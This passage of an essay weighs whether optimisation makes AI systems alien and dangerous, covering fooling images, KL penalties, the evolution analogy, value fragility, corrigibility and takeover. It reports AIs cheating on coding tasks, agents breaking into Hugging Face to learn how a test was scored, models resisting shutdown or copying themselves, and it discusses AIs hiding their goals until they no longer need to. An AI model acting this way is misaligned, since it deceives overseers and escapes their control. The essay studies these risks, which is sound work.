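Many of the fooling images make some sense once the viewer knows the category. The baseball has red stitching on a white background, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. The search found features that distinguish a category from the other 999 and was not rewarded for adding the rest of the object. It often repeated a feature many times because extra copies raised the classifier's confidence slightly. The repeated pleas in the fridge summary are much the same fault.

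Training classifiers to reject these images helped in one case but not in another. When the researchers added 9,000 fooling images to the training photographs as a new category, the classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. A classifier for handwritten digits was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of this training as before.

The researchers' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between categories. The range of possible images it would label "starfish" is vast, and real starfish photographs occupy a tiny part of it. A model that also learned how probable an image is could assign static a low probability and lower its confidence in the label.

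### A sturdier objective

The critics might seem to have won the argument, but the result depends on the classifier. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran a similar search against a classifier trained to resist small changes to its input. Ordinary training minimises the average error *L* on images *x* with labels *y*. Robust training minimises the error on the worst version of each image that a small change *δ* can produce:

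$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here Δ is the set of changes too small for people to notice. A classifier that relies on a faint texture does badly under this rule, because a small change can remove the texture or add it to the wrong image. To do well, a classifier has to rely on larger features, which people are more likely to use.

Santurkar and colleagues adjusted images to raise this classifier's score for a category and got recognisable animals and objects. They also turned horses into zebras and rough sketches into something like photographs. The classifier labelled only 45% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 57% for the one that Nguyen and colleagues fooled. A scorer that is more accurate on ordinary cases can therefore be worse to optimise against.

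The search had some help, because it began from a blurry image with the average colours and shapes of the target category and could move only a set distance from there. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) removes the first advantage by starting from noisy grey. It uses CLIP, a popular model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The paper reports mainly noise when the search uses ordinary CLIP and clearly recognisable features when it uses a robust version.

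Even the recognisable images seem to exploit weaknesses in other classifiers. The Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, depends on how confidently another classifier labels the images. The robust classifier's images scored 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, then one of the best image generators. But they did worse on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are in effect adversarial examples, so they tend to make other classifiers overconfident too.

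### A different route to the same score

The search method also affects how natural the result looks. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got natural-looking pictures of volcanoes and of Cambridge in winter from CLIP models without any robust training. They built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers at once. They also averaged the score over small shifts and added noise, so a pattern that worked only in one exact position gained little.

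This method makes the search favour broad shapes that stay consistent at every scale, but it doesn't rule out the fooling images, because the full-resolution layer can represent any image, including static. When Fort and Whitaker adjusted pixels directly, they got the usual noise.

However, CLIP also gives a high score to a picture that contains the words someone asked for, so their search tended to write the request into the image. To prevent this, they subtracted a score for "Optical Character Recognition". The problem is similar to the one in Yudkowsky's cauldron example, but here one extra term apparently dealt with most of it.

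Newer image models are still vulnerable. In *SPOOK* (October 2026), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues started from a white square and changed one colour value of one pixel at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the score. They made up to 50,000 attempts per image and altered less than 1% of the values. The results look like blank paper with a few coloured dots. The table gives the average similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, and how often an image matched its own target better than any of the other 999.

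| Model and target | Blank square | Dots | Real photographs | Intended target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, category names | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 94% |
| OpenCLIP, captions | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 88% |
| DINOv3, category averages | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 86% |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3 learned from images alone. Random dots don't have this effect, so the search causes it. A mix of the dots from the search and a real photograph of the same subject usually scores lower than either alone. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the dots and the photograph reach a high score by different routes.

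In these experiments, adjusting an image pixel by pixel to raise an ordinary model's score gives nonsense that no person would draw. Using a more robust score, or a search that favours the large-scale structure of real pictures, gives images people can recognise. The results therefore don't support the view that hard search always produces something alien, or the view that modern models no longer have the problem. Language models might look human for similar reasons, and there are several proposals for what serves as the more robust score or the better search in their case.

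### Pretraining on human text

The simplest proposal is that pretraining makes a language model resemble people before it receives any reward. A model can't predict human writing well without representing much of what people know and care about. Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that every approach that works today needs so much data that it would be harder to build an intelligent system *without* giving it a lot of information about human values, since a developer would have to start by excluding all language.

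Chatbots probably sound like people largely because reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does, and early in that training most of the behaviour available to strengthen is human. Grace's point about faces also applies here, because the model learned what a helpful answer is from examples rather than from a list somebody wrote.

But the summariser that wrote about the fridge also began as a good imitator of human summaries, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero had gone through ordinary pretraining before its reasoning became hard to read. Starting from human writing doesn't keep a model's output human-like when the reward favours something else. Human writing also includes fraud, propaganda and instructions for cheating in exams, so a model can stay close to it and still behave badly.

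A model can represent human values without acting on them. Yudkowsky's defenders say they always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want, and worried about whether it would care. His critics reply that some of his early writing treats learning what people want as a serious obstacle. Either way, pretraining gives much stronger evidence that models understand human concepts than that those concepts guide what they do.

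Systems can also develop human-looking traits without human data. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, yet researchers found concepts such as king safety inside it. Some concepts seem useful to anything that has to solve the same problem. Gyges accepts that a system trained only on something like pure mathematics would learn few human traits and be hard to steer towards human values.

### Penalties for leaving the human prior

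The KL penalty described earlier should also keep a model's results recognisably human, as long as its pretrained version imitates people.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that penalising departures from a model of human behaviour may fail to keep a sufficiently capable agent human-like. The model differs most from real people in situations unlike any in its training data. Limited data can't rule out that a person would respond to an unprecedented event by doing something simple and bizarre, so a good imitator gives that behaviour a small probability even if no person would ever do it.

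A small probability can be enough. Suppose the imitator thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that, after some new event, the person will follow a certain simple rule for ever. An agent that switches to the rule pays a total KL divergence of at most

$$\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8 \text{ nats}$$

This is the total divergence over the whole future, however many actions the agent takes. Each action that fits the rule raises the probability the imitator assigns to the person following it, so later actions add almost nothing to the total. The fridge summariser diverged about 18 times as much on one short text.

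The agent still needs an unprecedented event, but it can often create one, since almost any long text or unusual series of actions is new in some respect. It also needs a simple rule that earns a high reward. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every possible explanation of its data. Cohen and his co-authors say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They suggest using an imitator that defers to the person it imitates when it is unsure what they would do.

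The penalty probably helps current models look human, since even an imperfect imitator gives very low probabilities to most kinds of gibberish. But it protects least in new situations, where people would most want a capable system to behave predictably.

### Counting possible minds

Part of the case for expecting alien results rests on the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky has written about a space of minds a million bits wide, in which any claim that *some* mind has a given property has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ chances to be true. Human minds occupy a tiny part of this space, but that doesn't by itself show that a powerful AI will almost certainly fall outside that part.

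Gyges compares the argument from the number of possible minds to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists calculate that a useful protein is very unlikely to form by chance, but evolution changes proteins that already work. The proteins that detect red and green light, for example, are about 96% similar, so it is fairly easy to get one from the other, even though either would be very unlikely to appear from scratch. AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier models, so Gyges argues that the number of minds they could have drawn at random is irrelevant.

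Belrose and Pope (2024) make a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network with billions of adjustable numbers can fit its training examples in a huge number of ways, most of which give useless answers to anything new. If counting these ways were a good guide to the result of training, large networks would always fail on new examples. They often do very well, so training must strongly favour some solutions over others.

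These objections defeat any argument that depends on counting alone, but they don't show that training favours solutions that look human. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues tested could label new photographs well, yet it was often just as confident in its labels for regular patterns that people couldn't recognise. Training had favoured a good solution for photographs and left the classifier's response to other images more or less to chance.

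Gyges is also right that a search moves in steps from where it starts, but those steps can lead to results that no random draw would reach. Thompson's circuit evolved from working ancestors and ended up with parts that seemed to have no connection to the output. Small steps keep a result human-looking only if the score or the people in charge repeatedly push the search back towards human designs.

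Counting the possible outcomes can still be informative when someone has measured how the search samples them, as researchers did for the evolved robots that spun towards the light. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the motives a language model might acquire. Without one, neither the vast number of possible strange minds nor the success of networks on new examples is much evidence about what those motives would be.

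### An agent that doesn't try to fool itself

Some alignment researchers doubt that a capable agent would look for the equivalent of a fooling image. They imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard. In the other, he cares only about whether she thinks he works hard. The two boys behave alike while they are young, but as the second gets cleverer, he finds ways to impress her without working. The first boy could probably find them too, but he has no reason to look.

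On this account, the disaster comes from building an agent whose only aim is a high score from some evaluator. People don't normally work like that. Someone choosing between five ways to spend an afternoon picks the one that sounds most fun, and doesn't search for a plan that would trick their sense of fun into giving a high score. Similarly, an AI that had come to value diamonds would want diamonds, and wouldn't be drawn to a plan that only fooled its diamond detector.

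The argument is a good reason not to assume that every capable agent behaves like an evolutionary search on a classifier. The same researchers agree that an agent built to find the highest-scoring of all possible plans would exploit its evaluator, so they reject that design rather than the mathematics behind the worry.

It isn't clear that developers can reliably train a model to be like the first boy. Training rewards whatever gets a good mark, and both boys get the same marks for a long time. The models that METR caught cheating could often say correctly that users wouldn't want them to cheat, which suggests that knowing what users want isn't enough to make a model do it.

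An agent with good motives can also make this kind of error, because the plan it rates highest out of a great many tends to be one it has overrated. This hardly matters when it is choosing among five plans for an afternoon, but it might when it is choosing among a billion.

Another search can find mistakes in an evaluation even if the agent doesn't look for them. KataGo never searched for positions that it misjudged, but a program trained to beat it found them. A company that generates a thousand answers and keeps the highest-scoring one is also searching for its scorer's mistakes, whatever the goals of the model that wrote the answers.

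### Do different models learn the same thing?

A more ambitious explanation is that good models end up human-like because there is one best way to represent the world, and people are already close to it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose the first part of this, that one best way exists. A model turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and inputs that the model treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues argue that as models improve, they become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, even when one model has learned only from text and another only from images.

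Huh and colleagues used pictures and their captions to test whether vision and language models represent things similarly. If they do, the pictures closest to a given picture in the vision model should match the captions closest to its caption in the language model. Better language models matched vision models more closely. But the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would be a complete match, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity.

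Later findings are mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate the representations of one text model into those of another without any matched pairs of examples, which would be very hard if the two had little structure in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though models still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

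Fooling images provide another test, because two models that process images in the same way should be fooled by the same ones. The coloured dots that Gupta and colleagues made for OpenCLIP transfer only weakly to DINOv3, and those made for DINOv3 transfer only weakly to OpenCLIP. Both models do well on ordinary photographs, so their agreement seems to be strongest on inputs like those they trained on.

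When fooling images do transfer between models, they show that models can give an image the same label when people would not. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one classifier and tested them on another with a different design. The second classifier gave about one image in five the same label as the first, compared with the one in a thousand expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. Two classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starting points, matched on about 64%. The networks had learned some of the same features from the same photographs, but those features were not enough to make the images recognisable to people.

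Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. People had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out, and the researchers checked whether each model's representations implied the same choice. A model's size and design made almost no difference to how often it agreed with people. Its training data and training objective mattered much more.

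## Does an alien-seeming result make a system dangerous?

Most of the strange results so far could not hurt anyone. A sheet of coloured dots does no damage when a model scores it like a photograph, and a bent antenna is still just an antenna. The best-known argument that strangeness in AI could be deadly is about what an AI is motivated to do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it runs:

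1. Current training methods will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour.
2. The world that would best satisfy those drives is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could take over the world and reshape it to suit its drives.
4. So a superintelligence built by current methods would leave nothing that people value.

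The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a reply in 2025, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He thinks the drives may well turn out strange, and disagrees mainly about what would follow. A system with strange drives might have little interest in reshaping the world, or no good opportunity to do it. A dangerous goal also doesn't have to be strange in every way. Carlsmith notes that a machine devoted to making as many paperclips as possible could have the same idea of a paperclip as everyone else.

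### Reproduction and ice cream

The evidence that training produces strange drives comes largely from an analogy with natural selection. Over millions of years, genes spread when they helped their carriers leave descendants, so selection in effect trained humans for one thing, reproduction. Yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone cares how many copies of their genes exist. Selection instead gave people appetites that used to go along with having descendants. A liking for sugar, fat and salt kept our ancestors fed, and today it leads people to eat ice cream, which none of those ancestors ever tasted.

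The book imagines aliens who study early humans and try to predict what their descendants will most enjoy eating. The aliens could sensibly guess bear fat with honey and salt, but nothing about early humans would suggest that their descendants' favourite would be a frozen food. If training an AI is similar, its developers can't work out its eventual drives from what they rewarded, and drives that worked well in training may produce different behaviour afterwards.

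In a chatroom conversation some years before the book, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed why selection produced substitutes for reproduction rather than a desire for reproduction itself. Yudkowsky argued that a small mutation can make an animal dislike rotten food, but no small mutation could make it want as many descendants as possible and also know from birth that rotten food would reduce their number.

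Alexander raised a more hopeful comparison with children. A child punished for stealing could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught", but most children end up with some real aversion to stealing, and Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't too. Yudkowsky replied that some animals grow thicker coats in cold weather, but only because they have inherited the machinery for it, and a species without that machinery wouldn't grow one. He argued that children likewise respond to their upbringing with inherited machinery that an AI lacks.

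He also roughly estimated how much of this machinery there can be. The human genome has 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, or 750 megabytes in total. If a tenth of that is functional, and a tenth of the functional part wires the brain, the wiring instructions take up about 7.5 megabytes. Everything innate in human morality has to fit in that space, and the brain learns the rest during life. Gradient descent works on networks vastly larger than this and has no such bottleneck, so Yudkowsky expects it to find quite different solutions.

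Alexander suggested a simpler explanation for honest children. A five-year-old is bad at stealing and gets caught even when he thinks he won't, so he settles on "never steal" and never revisits the rule. An AI might learn the same way if developers catch its early attempts. Yudkowsky replied that experimental psychology had refuted the idea of a mind without instincts. For example, people are better at detecting cheats than at solving logically identical puzzles about letters and numbers. This is good evidence that people inherit machinery for social life, but weaker evidence that a mind without it couldn't learn the same rule, which was Alexander's question.

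### Did evolution have a target?

Kaj Sotala (2023) objects in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that natural selection never trained humans for one fixed thing. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until factories blackened the cities. Dark moths were then harder for birds to see and became more common. When the pollution fell, pale moths became the majority again. On Sotala's account, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at the time, and the favoured trait keeps changing.

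Some bacteria even evolve in a cycle. A strain that makes both a poison and its antidote kills off its rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so the poison disappears. Making the antidote is then wasteful too, and once it has also disappeared, making the poison gives a strain an advantage again. A developer training an image classifier doesn't keep reversing the selection criterion like this.

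Sotala also denies that contraception was a sudden break with the past. Foragers have long limited family size through infanticide, and one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia found 54 cases in 141 births. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. Humans care about sex, children and many other things much as they always did. He suggests that if the analogy shows anything, it is that an AI trained for a single purpose should keep to it more reliably than people have kept to their mix of purposes.

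One of the good objections from Sotala's readers is that each moth colour spread because it helped moths to survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction look like the constant criterion and colour like a means. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing itself may earn rewards with a trick that beats weak opponents, then stop earning them when its opponents learn to block the trick, but winning is the objective throughout. Sotala replies that the bacteria are rewarded for exactly opposite traits at different times. But a Go tactic can also switch from winning games to losing them, so his reply doesn't seem to answer the objection.

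Another reader thinks infanticide is a poor comparison with contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a great deal of energy. The same reader asks why so few men donate to sperm banks. A regular donor can have hundreds of children with very little effort, so a man who cared about spreading his genes would probably donate. Sotala replies that sperm banks didn't exist while human motives were evolving, so nothing selected for an interest in them. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with this reply, since they worry about what a system does with opportunities that its training never included.

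Sotala accepts that behaviour learned in one setting can have very different effects in another. But he thinks evolution gives no support for the stronger claim that an AI's behaviour will by default drift so far from its training as to be unrecognisable. A critic replies that the weaker claim is alarming enough, because curiosity and the fear of death had been part of human nature for all of history without ending a single disease, and then, in a moment by evolutionary standards, they led people to eradicate smallpox. Sotala answers that ancient people would have understood the eradication of smallpox and cheered the doctors.

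They agree that old drives can produce radically new behaviour, and the eradication of smallpox shows that such behaviour can be welcome. The analogy can't show how often it would be welcome in an AI, because human evolution is only one case.

Quintin Pope (2023) makes a different objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't have made them want it. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness in pretraining. Pope adds that selection couldn't have discouraged our ancestors from eating ice cream, because there wasn't any, whereas developers can avoid rewarding whatever bad behaviour they see. (*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* prefers breeding as a comparison.)

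The usual reply about concepts is that a system can know what people mean by honesty without being motivated by it. The reply about ice cream is more damaging, because developers can withhold a reward only for behaviour that occurs during training. If a harmful action becomes possible only later, they can't have withheld a reward for it, just as natural selection couldn't act against eating ice cream before ice cream existed.

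### When does training remove strange errors?

The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists, among the questions the chapter covers, whether bad drives would be a handicap that more training would remove. In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky answers this fairly precisely, using the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters.

Alexander asks whether an AI rewarded for accomplishments such as finding diamonds or killing dragons would single-mindedly pursue the next accomplishment or grow fond of food and good tools for their own sake. Yudkowsky first imagines a program built like AlphaGo and gives it a reward the first time it manages each accomplishment.

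Such a program could easily go wrong in odd ways. If it plans with a learned model of the game, its search may pick out the plans where the model is too optimistic about what kills a dragon. But those plans then fail in the game and earn no reward, and training corrects the model. If the program is used under the conditions it trained in, training has probably already exposed and corrected any error large enough to matter there. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence examining the program would still notice all sorts of crazy actions where a better one was available, but people would just see it playing better than they do.

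He thinks that developers could possibly get away with training a much more general AI in this way, if several conditions held:

- They can train it at length in conditions that exactly match those in which they will use it, and these never change.
- Nothing it does during training can kill its operators or break the larger system.
- The score captures everything they want.
- Its general intelligence doesn't exceed the human level.

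Yudkowsky says the whole difficulty of alignment is that no known task that meets these conditions could save the world from other, badly trained AIs.

KataGo fits part of this, since it was superhuman until an opponent searched for positions that it misjudged. Yudkowsky had said that an intelligent adversary could probably find such weaknesses in the Minecraft program too. However, his conditions describe a case where the method should be safe, and they don't show that it fails whenever one condition is missing. People use chatbots every day in situations that nobody trained them for, and the results are usually acceptable.

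### Good values and best possible worlds

Yudkowsky long argued that if an AI's values were even slightly wrong, extreme optimisation for them would lead to a world with almost nothing of value in it. This claim is known as the *fragility of value*.

Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning with two measures of how good a world is, the true one and a slightly wrong one. The two mostly agree about the worlds that people could bring about today. A superintelligence would search a far larger range of worlds, across which the two measures may be almost unrelated. The world that scores highest on the wrong measure would then probably score about as well on the true one as a random arrangement of matter, which contains no people, music or anything else worth having.

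This resembles the earlier calculation in which a heavy-tailed error, independent of value, brought expected value back to its starting level. When value and error followed bell curves, expected value kept rising. Nobody has measured which pattern fits possible worlds, so the argument for fragility is still a plausible guess about the shape of a distribution.

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander gives a reason to take the guess seriously. He starts with the word "happiness", which a child learns from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. Those cases don't settle whether happiness means being satisfied with one's life or having many pleasant feelings. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts and not notice until someone asks whether Finns, who report great satisfaction, are happier than Costa Ricans,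 who report more good feelings.

Alexander thinks moral theories work the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Taken to its extreme, though, utilitarianism leads to filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religion leads to everyone singing songs of praise for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to trains in the San Francisco area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

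Arm strength and grip strength stay fairly close even at the extremes, but Alexander doubts that moral theories do. A religious believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable, not merely second best. Alexander admits that he doesn't know how to describe this mathematically.

His examples are jokes, and few real utilitarians or believers would choose either future. But agreement on everyday cases is weak evidence of agreement on extreme ones. He also finds this conflict within himself, because any single principle repels him when taken far enough. If morality is only what people's reactions imply, there may be no correct extreme for an AI to aim at.

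A commenter on Alexander's post suggests collecting several value systems that agree on ordinary cases, then choosing the future whose lowest rating from any of them is highest. That would rule out both the rats and the cubes. It works only if at least one of the chosen systems gives a proposed future a low rating for whatever is wrong with it.

The new book depends less on near misses than Yudkowsky's older writing did. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current methods are too poor to come that close. He expects an AI to get some human values roughly right in training and then maximise them in ways nobody hoped for.

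### What about a person with unlimited power?

The argument for fragility is not specific to machines. Carlsmith points out that it also applies to small differences between two people, or between one person at different ages. If it is right, a kind and sensible neighbour with unlimited power would very probably create a world that the rest of us found worthless. Many people would find that hard to believe. They might expect the neighbour to make serious mistakes but still leave a world with friendship and decent food.

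Anyone who finds the conclusion about the neighbour absurd should trust the general argument less. The alternative is to accept the conclusion and worry about powerful humans too, as many people already do for more ordinary reasons.

Carlsmith mentions that the cases could be treated differently because AIs differ from people far more than people differ from each other. That is a reasonable answer, but it means giving up the claim that any flaw at all would be fatal. If the neighbour's small differences are tolerable, then values don't have to be exactly right, and the question becomes how large a difference is too large.

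History is not a clean test of the argument, which is about a ruler who doesn't need other people's cooperation and doesn't die. Every ruler so far has needed that cooperation and has eventually died. Selfishness also complicates the comparison, since two selfish people can have very similar characters and still want the world arranged to benefit different people.

Even good values wouldn't keep people in charge. Carlsmith argues that an AI with perfect values and enough power would have good reasons to take over, because it could do more good than quarrelling humans would. The world might then turn out well, but nobody could switch the AI off.

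### Systems that follow instructions

Carlsmith mainly replies that developers don't have to build an AI that people would trust to run the world. In Yudkowsky's terms, a *sovereign* AI has values so good that nobody would need to correct it, however hard it optimised. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but does as it is told and doesn't resist being corrected or shut down. Carlsmith accepts that current methods can't safely produce a sovereign. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares also think corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail.

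He thinks corrigibility can survive more error because it depends on judging actions, not on choosing a final state of the world. An honest person would refuse to lie today even if that meant telling five lies next week, because they judge each statement rather than trying to minimise the total number of lies. Similarly, a corrigible AI would reject any action that involves resisting shutdown, then choose among the remaining actions on other grounds.

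He compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with producing the most cat-like image possible. A roughly correct idea of a cat is enough for the first task, but the second may require a much better one, because the search will exploit any mistake in the idea. The experiments on fooling images support this, since the fooled classifiers could still label ordinary photographs.

Carlsmith invents a concept called "schmonesty" to make the same point about motives. Schmonesty matches the human concept of honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If caring about honesty would keep one AI from seizing power, caring about schmonesty may well do the same for another. Similarly, two friends may disagree about whether some far-fetched trick counts as a lie, but that alone is no reason to expect either of them to cheat the other.

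This is why he thinks the book's argument has a gap. An alien motive is one that would, in some situations, lead to behaviour that no human-like motive would. For disaster to follow, the AI has to meet one of those situations, and its odd behaviour there has to be an attempt to gain power over people. It could just as well be a foolish answer or a refusal to work. On his reading, the book mostly establishes that an AI's motives won't carry over perfectly to every situation, and then treats this as enough.

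The book argues that we should expect an AI to try to gain power. In a large mixture of drives, at least one is likely to be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that having some use for power isn't a sufficient reason to seize it. An AI with such a use might still be fairly satisfied with what it can get by cooperating, dislike the methods that a takeover requires, or fear the consequences of failing. If taking over had no drawbacks and were certain to succeed, even the faintest interest would be enough. For systems of intermediate ability, whose options developers can restrict, a takeover would have drawbacks and might fail.

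A company might also create long-term ambition on purpose, since customers will want AIs that can pursue a goal for years. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously than ambition arising by accident. But a goal pursued for years is still limited in time, and an AI could work towards it only because its instructions say so, dropping it when they change. Other jobs, such as watching for suspicious behaviour by other AIs, don't need long-term goals at all.

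### Has misbehaviour served strange goals?

In 2025 Carlsmith also observed that AIs had already deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted being shut down, but mostly for recognisable reasons. In some cases the AI was trying to be helpful, prevent harm or finish its task. In others it had taken on a familiar kind of character. A few systems may have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI acted against people in pursuit of a truly strange goal.

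He accuses some pessimists of counting only the evidence that supports their view. They were alarmed when Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, behaved badly in 2023, but they are not reassured that later chatbots have seldom behaved that way. If Sydney's behaviour was evidence that alignment is hard, the rarity of such behaviour since then must be some evidence that it is easier.

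The events of 2026 described earlier mostly fit his observation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, their aim seems to have been mainly to learn how their test was scored. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to pass coding tasks. Many human students have had the same two aims. The clearest example of a strange preference, ChatGPT's fondness for goblins, harmed no one.

But the break-in was just as serious even though its motive was understandable. An interest in scoring systems is also the sort of drive that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because it plausibly goes with high rewards in training and then persists where nobody wants it. The drive could have arisen just as they describe, even though it looks familiar. So the July incident supports Carlsmith's claim about what the goals have been like, but gives little support to the idea that recognisable goals are safer.

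Strange goals might also be the hardest to notice. Investigators infer what an AI was trying to do partly from its written reasoning, and some models' reasoning contains the strange passages described earlier. Carlsmith says he finds such passages creepy, and they are part of why he thinks it plausible that models' motives would look very strange to anyone who fully understood them.

### Routes that the rules don't cover

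A rule against lying stops an AI from taking power by lying. But an AI with a strong enough reason to want power, and enough ability, may find a way that involves no lies, or only statements that just avoid counting as lies. Writers on alignment call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The owner of the flooded workshop had the same problem with every new rule. Forbidding some ways of taking power helps less when there are many others.

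This weakens the comparison with cat photographs. When a classifier labels whatever pictures people happen to take, nothing is searching for its mistakes. A planning system might search for mistakes in a rule inside it, because the most effective plan the rule permits may be one it should have blocked. Whether this happens depends on whether the system is looking for ways around the rule or, like the boy who cares about working hard, doesn't want to find any.

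Carlsmith agrees that this is a real problem for an AI with long-term goals, and perhaps the most central one. But he points out that making the AI's motives less strange wouldn't solve it, because the problem would remain even if the AI's morals were entirely human. A saint with overwhelming power could probably find a way to take over without violating any of their principles.

Deciding how much an AI should care about a rule is also difficult. If it cares only a little, a large enough gain will outweigh the rule. If it treats the rule as absolute, it may become too cautious to be useful, since almost any action carries some small risk of breaking it. Carlsmith therefore favours a strong but limited weight, which somebody would have to get roughly right. An AI might also come to understand the world in such different terms that its old idea of lying no longer clearly applied to anything.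 And very capable minds may tend to want to go their own way, which developers would have to struggle against permanently.

Yudkowsky has also argued that powerful agents will come to act as if maximising one consistent goal, because inconsistent agents waste resources. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each swap and end up where they began. An AI that pursues distant outcomes but refuses certain actions might seem inconsistent in a similar way. Carlsmith is unconvinced. He argues that an AI can always refuse to lie without having circular preferences, and that even a real inconsistency may waste very little. A person who wants to succeed would usually gain more from going to the gym or taking a public speaking class than from making their preferences consistent.

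He is fairly optimistic about writing suitable instructions. Many of the worst actions, such as resisting shutdown, are easy to name in advance. An AI that understands people could also follow a general instruction to behave corrigibly, and other AIs could help find gaps in the wording.

He also notes that people have argued that value is fragile, but nobody has made a similar argument about corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that a small change in an AI's rules usually leads it to try to seize power, even when the change made no difference to its behaviour in any test. That is a fair challenge, but nobody has shown that corrigibility is robust either, so the question remains open. The programmers who tried to repair KataGo found that defences learned from known attacks didn't stop new ones.

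### From safe tests to real opportunities

Developers can test how an AI behaves when it has no chance of doing serious harm. They may later give it that chance, and they will then depend on its good behaviour carrying over. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make this harder to rely on, because people can't predict how an unfamiliar concept will apply to a new case.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the change of circumstances to be enormous. They write that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could avoid increasing an AI's intelligence and its options at the same time. They could increase its abilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at its new level, and then give it more freedom. The AI would then face new opportunities with a mind its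 developers had already studied. This sounds sensible, but companies would have to stop and test after every significant improvement, and each fears falling behind the others.

Testing can reveal a lot about what a system values. Carlsmith remarks that experiments on early humans would soon have shown that they didn't value reproduction for its own sake. Offering them reliable contraception would have been enough to find out. AI developers can run thousands of such tests, whereas natural selection involved none.

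The early humans, though, had no reason to hide what they wanted. An AI with a long-term goal that people would reject has a reason to behave well until it no longer has to, and strange drives are one way it could acquire such a goal. Developers could then learn very little from good test results. Carlsmith is very worried about this, and his comparison with image classifiers doesn't help here, because classifiers don't fake their performance. He does find it interesting that, by 2025, systems that seemed close to being able to deceive their developers in this way had not been caught reasoning that people would hate the world they wanted.

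His optimism is therefore limited. He hopes that AIs somewhat more capable than today's, and about as reliable, will follow instructions well enough to do most of the research on making their successors safe. If some of them misbehave, the others could help deal with it. He accepts that an AI able to destroy the world would have to meet a far higher standard than an image classifier.

He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on superintelligent systems to turn down chances to gain power if their motives are strange. He thinks this is more likely to work than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it. He wants researchers to use the earlier systems to find either a way to give AIs motives that people understand or a different way to build them.
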